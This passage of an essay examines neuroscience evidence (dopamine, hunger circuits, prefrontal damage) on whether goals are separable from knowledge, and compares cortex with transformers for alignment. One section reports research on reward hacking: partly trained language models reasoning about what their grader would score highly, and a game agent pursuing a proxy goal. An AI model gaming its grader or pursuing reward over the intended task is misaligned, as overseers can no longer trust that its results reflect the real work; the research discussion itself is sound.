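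If this account is broadly right, a cell in the striatum resembles a linear decoder. It adds up inputs from many cortical neurons, and dopamine adjusts the weights. Mixed selectivity in the cortex would then let the striatum link an action to a particular combination of cue, rule and stimulus. That would explain why an animal with fairly simple goals might need a highly mixed prefrontal code.

Experiments also show that dopamine can reinforce behaviour directly. Mice learn to press a lever when the only result is a flash of light that stimulates their dopamine neurons, and some keep pressing even when each flash comes with a shock to the feet. Mice avoid having the activity of these neurons reduced.

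But prediction errors can't fully explain goals. The formula takes r as given, so it doesn't explain why juice is worth much more to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just drunk plenty. It also adjusts values only after experience. If the trained monkey drank until it lost interest in juice, the cue's stored value would stay at 1 until the monkey received more juice and found it less rewarding. Rats in devaluation tests change their behaviour without any such experience.

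Hunger may affect the dopamine signal itself. *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* compared normal mice with mice whose hunger neurons could not properly sense the body's energy supply. The experimenters dropped a piece of wood, ordinary food or a peanut butter chip into the cage and measured dopamine release in the striatum, when the mice had eaten and when they had fasted. The paper concludes that these neurons help link the body's state to the dopamine signal, which is one way a reward's value could rise and fall with need.

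### Mice without dopamine

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, bred mice that could not make dopamine. They disabled a gene that the brain needs to produce it, then restored the gene in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related chemical. A few weeks after birth, the mice moved very little and stopped feeding, and without treatment they starved. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than normal mice.

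These mice started eating almost at once after receiving L-DOPA, which suggests that dopamine does more than drive learning, because a teaching signal changes what an animal does on later occasions. But L-DOPA also restored their ability to move, which could account for some of the change.

*A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) gives a clearer example of a need that doesn't lead to action. The experimenters injected mice with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, or with a substance that stops cells from using sugar. Mice without dopamine adjusted their blood sugar more or less normally but, unlike ordinary mice, didn't eat in response. Using a virus to restore dopamine production in the middle of the dorsal (upper) striatum kept them alive and feeding, but they still didn't eat in response to a sudden lack of sugar. Everyday feeding and emergency feeding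 therefore seem to depend on at least partly different circuits.

*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that mice given a similar treatment learned to press a lever for food and pressed as much as normal mice, even when each successive reward required more presses. The paper attributes the untreated mice's failure to a lack of motivation, not an inability to learn.

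A later experiment complicates this account. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) filmed dopamine-deficient mice one day and three days after their last dose of L-DOPA. After one day, dopamine in the striatum is below 2% of normal, and after three it is too low to detect. During the first six hours of the night, the mice still went to their food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long at it, but they ate less. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the mice were still motivated to eat and suggest that they may have had trouble swallowing, as some people with Parkinson's disease do.

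The food was a soft gel in the home cage, so reaching it took little effort. Fujita and colleagues also counted any contact between the mouth and the gel as eating, which makes it hard to tell how vigorously the mice tried to eat. The mice may therefore have lost their willingness to work for food, but the result shows that starvation alone is poor evidence that an animal has stopped wanting food.

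These mice may also have adapted to living without dopamine. When Fujita and colleagues gave normal mice haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, the mice stopped eating entirely for the three hours of filming. The same drug had no significant effect on eating in the dopamine-deficient mice, which suggests that their brains had developed other ways to support it. So we can't assume that their brains differ from normal ones only in lacking dopamine.

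### Wanting and liking

Animals without dopamine don't seek food, but they still seem to enjoy it. Mice that can't make dopamine strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, as Kistner, Lhommée and Krack (2014) point out in *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. Rodents that lack dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, also show normal signs of enjoying pleasant tastes. These findings count against the earlier view that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward, and that animals without it don't seek food because they no longer enjoy it.

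Many researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the motivation to seek it and work for it. Dopamine seems to matter more for wanting. Rodents with too little dopamine run less and press levers less to get food, but they eat as much as before, or more, when tasty food is freely available.

A mouse without dopamine can like sugar and still fail to work for food, so liking differs from wanting. Both also differ from knowledge, such as a sated rat's knowledge of how to get grain. Of the three, wanting is closest to a goal in the alignment sense, because a goal has to select actions.

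Parkinson's disease provides evidence from people because it kills dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which is part of the basal ganglia and one of the two main dopamine areas of the midbrain. The best-known symptoms are tremor, stiffness and slow movement, but many patients also become apathetic and lose initiative. Kistner and colleagues note that patients who have lost the motivation for any other physical activity may still snack when tasty food is within easy reach, because they still enjoy the taste. In contrast, they also report that drugs that imitate dopamine lead some patients to eat compulsively.

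We shouldn't attribute all of the apathy to the loss of dopamine, because Parkinson's disease also damages cells that release serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. It also kills some of the appetite-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus and, in its later stages, affects the cortex. The compulsive eating points more directly to dopamine, since it can begin after patients start taking a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. Together with the rodent experiments, it is good evidence that dopamine affects how strongly people pursue outcomes they already know about and enjoy.

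### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes has built a broader theory of motivation from findings like these. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, starts life with little useful content and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies innate reactions and drives, and the signals that train the learning subsystem. He thinks the learning subsystems of squirrels and people work in much the same way, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to deceive or impress others mostly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

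Such a theory has to explain how fixed wiring can respond to learned ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. The shame depends partly on innate circuits, but no gene could specify which neurons in her cortex would come to represent "admired colleague". Those neurons acquired that role through her experience, and different neurons would have it in someone else's brain.

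Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls thought assessors translate a thought, whatever its content, into a standard set of predictions that fixed circuits can use. Each thought assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or the reaction to a sweet taste. It learns by strengthening connections from neurons that improve the prediction and weakening the others. One thought assessor predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and Byrnes expects most to be in and around the striatum.

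Suppose you are thirsty and it occurs to you that there is juice in the fridge. On Byrnes's account, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Your learning subsystem produces the thought of walking to the fridge and drinking the juice.
2. Thought assessors predict the steering subsystem's responses to this, including its response to a sweet drink.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about your body, including how dehydrated you are, and sends back a signal that the thought is good.
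4. The signal strengthens the thought, so it persists and leads you to get up. If the signal had been bad, the thought would have faded and another would have taken its place.

This could also explain why devaluation works without new experience. After you drink two glasses of juice, the plan and your knowledge of the fridge haven't changed, and the thought of juice still leads to the same prediction of a sweet drink. But your body no longer needs one, so the thought gets a weaker signal.

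Some evidence fits this theory well. Young songbirds learn by listening to an adult and comparing their own attempts with the song they remember. Asterisk describes dopamine neurons in these birds that respond to how close each note comes to the remembered version. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. So a dopamine signal can depend on a learned standard and on the situation, rather than on a simple reward such as food. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control how strongly an isolated animal seeks company.

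None of this shows that thought assessors exist in the form Byrnes proposes. Other theories could also explain how birds compare their songs with a memory. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, acknowledges that its details are far from validated and that testing them would probably require large new brain-mapping projects.

The boundary between the subsystems may also be less clear than the names suggest. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* reports that stimulating cells in the central amygdala made hydrated mice drink. Byrnes places the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe involved in emotion, in the learning subsystem. Those cells might act by triggering circuits in the brainstem, so the result doesn't refute him. But it does mean we can't conclude that a drive originates in certain cells just because stimulating them produces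 it.

### Cell types and the reward function

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports the division in a different way, using recent atlases of the whole mouse brain. Researchers make these atlases by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells, grouping cells with similar gene activity into types, and locating each type in the brain. The atlases contain thousands of types.

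The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the atlases show the greatest variety of neuron types in deeper regions, including the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum (part of the basal ganglia). Areas of the cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local variations, and the same is true within the striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Most of the small clusters of cells that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types.

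Chen and Macosko interpret these data using Byrnes's two subsystems. They argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by adding more copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding units. A system of innate drives needs a different circuit for each job, so it grows by adding new types of cell. They conclude that the steering subsystem acts as the brain's "reward function", which in reinforcement learning is the rule that sets the reward for each outcome. They compare it to the part of a chess program that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, from which all the program's strategies follow.

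The atlas data fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Gene activity can distinguish two cell types without showing what either does. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and many reflexes. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. Much of the variety could therefore come from circuits for bodily functions unrelated to reward. The thalamus doesn't clearly fit the interpretation either, since it is among the regions with the most cell types but is missing from their lists of both subsystems. Their proposal also isn't independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring it.

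Stimulation experiments are better evidence that these regions make outcomes matter. Chen and Macosko cite experiments on rodents in which activating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or a response resembling social isolation. They also cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain made patients feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. An electrode in a human brain affects many cells and passing fibres, so these cases can't identify the cell type responsible. But they suggest that these regions influence more than hunger and thirst.

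### What prefrontal recordings leave out

The work on drives and dopamine suggests an objection to the argument from the brain, because whether an animal pursues an outcome depends partly on cells that the prefrontal recordings didn't include. In the experiments on thirst neurons, stimulating a small group of cells was enough to make a mouse lick hundreds of times for water it would otherwise have ignored. The stimulation presumably didn't change what the mouse knew about water or how to drink it. Even a complete recording of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex during the matching task would have left out the corresponding cells.

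This weakens the third premise, that brains pursue goals well without a separate goal module. A mixed code in prefrontal cortex is no evidence against specialised motivational circuits elsewhere. The hypothalamus and nearby regions contain cells that look specialised when researchers turn them on or off, which is the most important test here. Hunger neurons drive eating, and silencing thirst neurons stops dehydrated mice from drinking but not from taking in salt.

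A defender of the argument could reply that an animal can plan around motivational signals only if they reach the cortex. Thirst signals do reach parts of the cortex, and the activity of some orbitofrontal neurons varies with the value of a juice. Animals with prefrontal damage also adjust less when an outcome loses its value. Prefrontal neurons may therefore carry an outcome's current value, perhaps mixed with much other information. If so, the recordings missed the source of that value but may have captured some of its effects.

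The reply has some force, and it rules out the simple view that the hypothalamus holds goals and the cortex merely carries them out. Chen and colleagues' mice pressed the correct lever because they were hungry and because they had learned what it did. Hunger neurons supplied only the hunger. For human goals, such as finishing a degree, the learned part must be far larger, and nobody has traced how innate drives contribute to it. But the original inference still lacks evidence. To show that the brain's goals are mixed with everything else, researchers would have to change what an animal wants, record from both prefrontal cortex and the circuits that supply its drives, and find that they couldn't separate the change from the animal's other knowledge and skills.

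## Does a localised source of reward mean that goals are localised?

Someone defending the argument from the brain can accept that specialised cells drive hunger and thirst, and still deny that those cells amount to a goal module. Suppose a woman campaigns for twenty years for a worldwide ban on landmines, studying treaty law, moving abroad to be near the negotiations, and carrying on after losing several votes. No innate circuit could represent a landmine treaty, because neither landmines nor treaties existed when the hypothalamus evolved. But the ban is a goal in the alignment sense, and a clearer example than a mouse's food, because it guides her actions in many situations and stays the same when she changes her methods.

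Innate circuits presumably helped her acquire this goal. On Byrnes's theory, they might have made her feel distress when she met injured children, and pleasure when people she admired approved of her work. The same circuits could have led her to campaign for prison reform if she had met different people. So even with a complete map of these circuits, we couldn't work out what she was campaigning for without looking at what she had learned.

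### Reward as a training signal

Textbooks on reinforcement learning often describe an agent as trying to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He thinks training an agent with rewards will not generally make it a reward optimiser.

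An agent can learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, mentions an agent that received rewards for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running right earned the reward too.

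Turner's argument rests on what reward does inside a network. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he discusses, the agent takes an action and receives a reward r. Each weight w in the network then changes by

Δw = α · r · ∂(log p)/∂w,

where p is the probability the network had given to that action and α sets the size of the step. Reward multiplies the change, but the network doesn't need to detect or represent it.

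Take a cleaning robot with two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the robot sees rubbish, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the wall is blue. The robot reaches out and grabs with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. In a blue room, the robot happens to grab some rubbish, and its trainer gives it a reward of 1. The derivative for each weight is (1 − p) times its input, so if α is 0.5, both weights rise to 0.25. The next time the robot sees rubbish, it has a 62% chance of grabbing it in a blue room and a 56% chance in a white room. The reward has made the robot respond more to rubbish and, by accident, to blue walls. It hasn't made the robot seek reward, because the robot has no input that stands for reward.

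Turner argues against assuming that reward will become the goal. He says a robot in a blue room could in principle come to care about blue walls, and asks why we should take the idea of it caring about reward more seriously. Some people reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim. He also argues that if an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the door and wanting to reach red things.

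Turner also thinks that an intelligent agent would often choose not to press its own reward button. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, so less rubbish would get cleared up. Similarly, the campaigner might refuse a drug that gave her all the satisfaction of winning, because it would leave the mines in the ground.

### Agents that know about reward

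The cleaning robot is too simple to support much of this by itself. Suppose it had a third input, x₃, which was 1 whenever it predicted a reward. If it made that prediction just before it grabbed the rubbish, the weight on x₃ would also rise to 0.25. An agent that already thinks about reward can therefore learn to act on those thoughts. Turner allowed for this in 2022, writing that someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be may become more inclined to do things for the reward. But he expected an artificial agent to learn about its task first and about reward only after it had formed other goals.

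He no longer makes that argument about language models. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he points out that these models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it from the start. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly, without special prompting, about what their grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) would score highly.

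Such reasoning doesn't prove that a model wants reward for its own sake. As Turner notes, a model might write "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeat something it has read about AI, or want reward as a means to something else. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a true reward optimiser, but his original argument is now much weaker for language models than for a robot that learns everything from scratch.

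People also seem to care about reward to some extent, so reward can become a goal. Turner guesses that most of us would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, and a commenter on his later post gives drug addiction as another example.

Another problem with applying Turner's argument to the brain is that he limits it to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's tendencies without having it predict the results of its actions. In those methods, reward affects the agent only by changing its weights. But an animal's drives also affect its choices directly, without new learning, as devaluation tests show. The campaigner's innate circuits may likewise help keep her going today, as well as having shaped her in the past. If a disease destroyed them, she might lose interest in the ban. That would show that her goal depends on those circuits, but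 they wouldn't contain any description of it.

### Dopamine neurons are not all alike

Dopamine neurons are more varied than the idea of a subcortical goal module suggests, since that idea implies a fairly uniform reward system whose cells carry one kind of signal. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), mice learned that a one-second tone predicted a reward. The experimenters recorded from individual neurons and then labelled each one to confirm that it made dopamine.

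Of the 52 neurons, 17 carried information about licking, 16 about the reward, 9 about the tone and 8 about other movements. Thirteen, a quarter of the total, carried more than one of these, and 20 carried none. Those 20 may respond to something that Avvisati and colleagues didn't measure, or they may signal prediction errors, which didn't arise here because the mice fully expected the reward. The study therefore shows that some dopamine neurons have mixed selectivity, but most of those recorded did not show it in this task.

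Neurons in the two main dopamine areas of the midbrain responded almost identically, and cells carrying the same variable didn't cluster together. Avvisati and colleagues used each cell's position and proteins to infer which part of the striatum it probably connects to, and neurons grouped this way were more alike. For example, neurons that seemed to connect to the lower outer part responded strongly to the reward, while those that seemed to connect to the upper inner part did not.

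Genetic differences between dopamine neurons seem to matter even more. In *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023) recorded from the fibres of three genetic types in mice running on a treadmill. The mice sometimes got an unexpected reward or a puff of air in the face. Two types responded to rewards and became active when the mouse slowed down. The third, identified by the gene *Anxa1*, barely responded to rewards and became active when the mouse sped up. Neurons that signal reward prediction errors should have responded to these rewards, because they were unexpected.

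That looks more like a categorical code than a mixed one, but the two studies are compatible. Azcorra and colleagues measured the combined activity of many fibres at each site, so their results show how the types differ on average but not how much each cell mixes signals. Avvisati and colleagues recorded single cells and found that a cell's likely destination explained only some of the differences between cells. Both studies are evidence against a single reward message sent everywhere. But even if dopamine neurons fell into perfectly distinct types, that alone wouldn't make them a goal module, because a type can specialise in signalling acceleration without representing anything the mouse is trying to achieve.

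Some dopamine signals affect what an animal learns about as well as how much it learns. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) recorded dopamine fibres in mice that would later learn to turn a wheel in response to striped patterns. Before the mice had received any reward in the task, fibres in one part of the striatum responded to patterns on the opposite side of the screen. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side. When the researchers stimulated these fibres as such patterns appeared, the mice did better on that side than on the other. So the reward system can influence what an animal learns about before the animal has learned what earns reward.

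### Prediction errors depend on what an animal has learned

The reward system is also hard to separate from learned knowledge. In *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues (2019) trained two monkeys to choose between moving patterns of different colours. One colour earned juice for at least 30 trials, then the reward switched to the other without warning. The patterns also differed in position and direction of motion, which determined where the monkey had to look and how it had to respond, but not which pattern earned juice.

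The team recorded 1,960 units in two prefrontal areas and two parts of the striatum. Of the neurons that met their criteria for analysis, 53% carried a prediction error that depended on what the monkey had chosen. One cell in the ventral (lower) striatum responded to surprising outcomes after the monkey chose one colour but not after it chose the other. These choice-dependent errors appeared on average about a tenth of a second later than general ones. They arose about 310 milliseconds after feedback in the anterior cingulate, 330 in the caudate (part of the upper striatum), 385 in the lateral prefrontal cortex and 428 in the ventral striatum.

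Oemisch and colleagues contrast their results with a simpler scheme, in which the ventral striatum computes one general error and sends it to the prefrontal cortex, where other neurons already represent the features. Feature-specific errors were too widespread for that scheme to explain fully. The figure of 53% may overstate how common they are, because it counts neurons that signalled a positive, negative or unsigned error for any of colour, position or motion. Even so, the signals that help a monkey learn from reward seem to include a good deal of information about what it has just chosen.

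Damage to the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, can also change the signals of dopamine neurons. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024), an odour signalled which of two wells would give a rat sugar water, or that the rat could choose either. The experimenters then changed the size or timing of the rewards without warning. In rats with an intact hippocampus, dopamine neurons responded more to an unexpected reward at first and less as the rats got used to it. This change was significant in 13 of the 44 neurons that responded to reward, compared with 5 of 66 in rats with hippocampal damage on the same side as the electrodes. For rewards that did not arrive, the numbers were 7 of 44 and 2 of 66.

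The damaged rats' dopamine neurons still responded roughly normally to the odours. The rats also chose as well as the others, which Zhang and colleagues expected because the damage affected only one side of the brain. They suggest that the hippocampus helps a rat keep track of which block of trials it is in, and so which reward to expect. In their earlier experiment, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had largely abolished the response to a missing reward.

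These results give the defender limited support. Prediction errors depend on learned expectations, so damage to areas that store knowledge should disturb these errors. That doesn't show that those areas determine why sugar water is rewarding. Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus could be as specialised as they seem, even if the dopamine neurons they influence also draw on much of the cortex.

### Reward signals across the whole brain

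The International Brain Laboratory has looked for reward signals on a much larger scale. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings made in 12 laboratories, using 699 probes in 139 mice. The mice did the wheel-turning task that Posani and colleagues analysed, in which a correct turn brought water and a wrong turn brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The main analysis used 62,857 well-isolated neurons from 201 brain regions.

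In the fifth of a second after this feedback, a decoder could distinguish correct from incorrect trials in nearly every region, often almost perfectly. When Meshulam and colleagues pooled neurons across sessions, activity differed significantly between the two in every region. Signals about the picture and the choice were much rarer. Only 0.5% of neurons distinguished the picture's side in the first tenth of a second after it appeared, and 4% distinguished the coming choice just before the mouse moved, once the analysis held the other variables constant.

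A mouse that has just received water also starts licking, tastes and swallows, and it hears the click of a valve instead of a burst of noise. A decoder can use any of these differences to tell the two kinds of trial apart, so its success doesn't show that reward is mixed into everything the brain does. During rewards, activity in many regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, in time with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues infer that movement had more influence than reward itself. The clearest early signals came partly from regions that process sound.

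The timing also makes it hard to treat these signals as a goal, because a goal has to help select the action and these signals followed the outcome, after the mouse had made its choice. A signal that reaches nearly every region after a reward might help the mouse learn, prepare it for the next trial, or simply reflect drinking. To separate reward from licking, Meshulam and colleagues suggest stimulating dopamine neurons without giving water, or comparing the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk its fill. The second experiment would apply the logic of outcome devaluation to the whole brain. A signal that stayed the same when water lost its value would probably reflect drinking.

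Widespread reward signals are therefore weak evidence about whether goals are localised. They don't show that goals are spread throughout the brain, since they might all be consequences of reward, or that goals are confined to a few regions, since the feedback analysis didn't look for goals.

### Patients who work less for others

Brain damage provides better evidence that the cortex affects what people care about. The most relevant patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity followed the usefulness of objects in the desert island experiment. Many of them seem to know what they ought to do. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), they typically judge moral questions, such as whether to cheat on taxes, much as other people do. But *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013) describes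 such patients as indifferent when someone breaks social or moral rules, with little empathy for the victims.

The patients answer most moral questions normally, which suggests that they have kept a good deal of social knowledge, though such questions test it only indirectly. But they tend to neglect whether someone meant to cause harm, and they are more willing than other people to say they would kill one person with their own hands to save several.

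*The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) reports that these patients turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people do. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Refusing costs the patients money, so it would be too simple to say that they have lost their emotions and now reason coldly. The review also notes that in moral dilemmas people judge what someone ought to do, whereas in the game they can win or lose real money. To find out what patients care about, we need to see what they do when they have something to lose.

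Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They compared 25 patients with ventromedial damage to 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle for two to ten credits, all worth real money. The squeeze took 30% to 70% of their maximum strength. The credits went to the participant on half the trials and to an anonymous person they had briefly met on the rest.

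The ventromedial patients chose to work for their own money about as often as everyone else, and earned about as much. But they chose to work less often when the money was for the other person, and they squeezed less hard. They earned that person 27% fewer credits than healthy people did and 24% fewer than patients with other damage. The groups had similar cognitive ability and similar levels of apathy, so a general loss of intelligence or drive is unlikely to explain the difference.

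The task told the patients who would benefit and by how much, so they presumably knew that ten credits were worth more to the other person than one, but how much that benefit motivated them had changed. Their damage was in the cortex, and whatever made money worth an effort to them still worked well enough when the money was their own. This is hard to explain if a subcortical module contains a person's goals and the cortex only works out how to achieve them.

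But the result doesn't show that caring about others is spread throughout the cortex. When Lockwood and colleagues mapped the damage in more detail, they linked the drop in helping to an area near the midline. Damage further to the side was associated with relatively more willingness to help. If that finding holds up in more patients, different parts of even this one region affect the same motive in opposite ways. The argument from the brain requires goals to be inseparable from other processing, and this finding seems to be some evidence against that.

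Injuries in childhood suggest that the region also matters for learning what to care about. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (2020) describes two people who had ventromedial injuries before the age of ten. In their early twenties they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Early damage seems to harm general thinking less than later damage does, but it seems to harm social and moral reasoning more. Two cases are weak evidence, and someone injured that young may never have acquired the social knowledge that an adult patient keeps. But the cases fit the idea that the cortex helps turn innate reactions into lasting concern for other people.

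### The objection that survives

One version of the objection from subcortical circuits is that goals are located in a module beneath the cortex. This is close to the truth for hunger, although hunger neurons don't specify a lever or a pellet. But a subcortical module for the landmine campaigner's goal would have to represent something she could only have learned. Such a module is even less plausible given Lockwood and colleagues' patients, because damage to their cortex changed whom they would work for.

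One can still object, more modestly, that the source of a goal is partly separate from its learned content. Researchers can change a mouse's hunger without changing what it knows about levers. Conversely, two sisters with much the same innate drives can devote their lives to different causes because their experiences differed. The separation is only partial because learned expectations shape dopamine signals, which in turn influence what an animal learns.

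This is much less than Carlsmith's goal slot, since no known change to the hypothalamus would turn a landmine campaigner into a prison reformer without changing the rest of her mind. The third premise of the argument from the brain is therefore more plausible for complex human goals than for hunger. But even if her hypothalamus has no slot for the goal of banning landmines, that goal could still have its own subspace in her cortex, which a suitable decoder could read and an experimenter could, in principle, change.

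## Which differences between cortex and transformers weaken the comparison?

Even if researchers could record from the landmine campaigner's cortex and found that her goal had no subspace of its own, they could not conclude anything about language models without the fourth premise of the argument from the brain, that artificial networks resemble cortex in the relevant way. Most language models are transformers, which differ from cortex in many respects. Differences that affect only how the system computes matter much less here than those that affect where a goal could come from or how long it could last.

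### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum for each token is called its residual stream. Most transformer layers have two parts, attention and a feedforward network.

Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head scores the current token and each earlier one by comparing the current token's query with their keys. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's residual stream. If the only two tokens had scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer has several heads, which can weight different tokens most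 heavily.

The feedforward layer works on each token separately. It typically expands the token's vector into more units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and compresses the result before adding it to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again.

### Where the reward is

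A monkey's thirst neurons influence its behavior throughout its life, but a language model normally has nothing equivalent. During training, a separate program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights when they release the model, so it receives no reward signal in ordinary use.

Much of the training doesn't use reward either, since developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Byrnes, who traces all human desires to innate drives, argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that language models get most of their abilities from this kind of imitation. He contrasts them with systems that learn from reward, such as the game-playing program MuZero, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A language model trained only to predict text can still write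 convincingly about what a character wants and how she plans to get it.

Much of the evidence that motivation is separable from knowledge in the brain comes from built-in drives. For example, Chen and colleagues stimulated hunger neurons in well-fed mice and made them work for food without teaching them anything about it. An ordinary language model has no such neurons, so this evidence doesn't apply to it. Any motivations it has must depend on the same set of learned weights as its knowledge, but the two could still be separable, just as two signals can be separable when they share neurons. Training might also produce units that track expected reward, so a model without built-in drives could still have learned ones.

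The lack of drives also makes outcome devaluation harder to test in language models. Feeding a rat changes how much it values grain without changing what it knows about the levers. An experimenter can tell a language model in the prompt that an outcome has lost its value, but this may test only whether the model can use information about what someone values. Training the model again is another option, but it may change much more than the model's motivation.

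Training and use aren't entirely separate. Developers can resume training after release, and a model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If an agent's prompt includes its score so far, the score can affect what it does next. But the model processes the score as text, like the rest of the prompt, and how it responds depends on what it has already learned.

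### Keeping something in mind

In the matching task, the sample picture disappeared during the delay, so the monkey had to remember it. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, explain that feedback loops let cortex maintain and revise its state. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Its recurrence comes from adding each new token to the text and processing the longer text, and attention gives it direct access to any earlier token.

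A system with this kind of memory can still have human limitations. In the N-back task, people see a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They do worse as N grows, and they often report a match for lures, which are letters that match an earlier one at the wrong distance. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave a text version of the task to 15 language models with up to 14 billion parameters, from three somewhat older families. All of them did worse as N grew, even though every letter remained in the input. When N was 2, the typical model reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

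The models' residual stream contained the information needed to avoid this mistake. A linear decoder reading it could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly. When N was 2, it correctly classified 95% of the lures that the typical model had mistaken for matches. Gong then tried two ways to improve the models' performance. Making the most important attention heads focus more sharply barely helped. Removing half of the information about the identities of the irrelevant letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The models' errors therefore came mainly from irrelevant letters interfering with the decision, and much less from failing to find the right letter.

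*M³Eval* (2026) found a different pattern in models that process video. People's accuracy fell as N grew, but the models' accuracy stayed flat or rose, which the paper attributes to attention's equal access to old and recent clips. However, many of the models scored only slightly above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Gong's result suggests that two systems can store information differently and still behave the same way. It also complicates the idea of a separable goal. Letter identity had its own 19-dimensional subspace, which Gong could edit selectively, but the letters still interfered with decisions they should not have affected. A goal with its own subspace might likewise influence decisions where it isn't relevant, or fail to influence those where it is.

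Memory matters more when we ask how long a goal can last. As *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) points out, a standard transformer discards its activations at the end of each call. Only the weights and any saved text carry over to the next one. So if a model has the same goal in two unrelated conversations, either the goal depends on the weights or both prompts produce it. An agent that works on a project for several days might keep its goal in a file, where a person could read and change it. The goal would then be separable in a very simple sense, although the agent's weights would still determine whether it pursued that goal.

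### Two kinds of mixing

Nonlinear mixing differs from superposition, but researchers sometimes treat mixed selectivity in the brain and superposition in artificial networks as the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), for example, says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also groups these ideas together, though it notes that neuroscientists value mixing because it makes codes flexible, while interpretability researchers see it as an obstacle.

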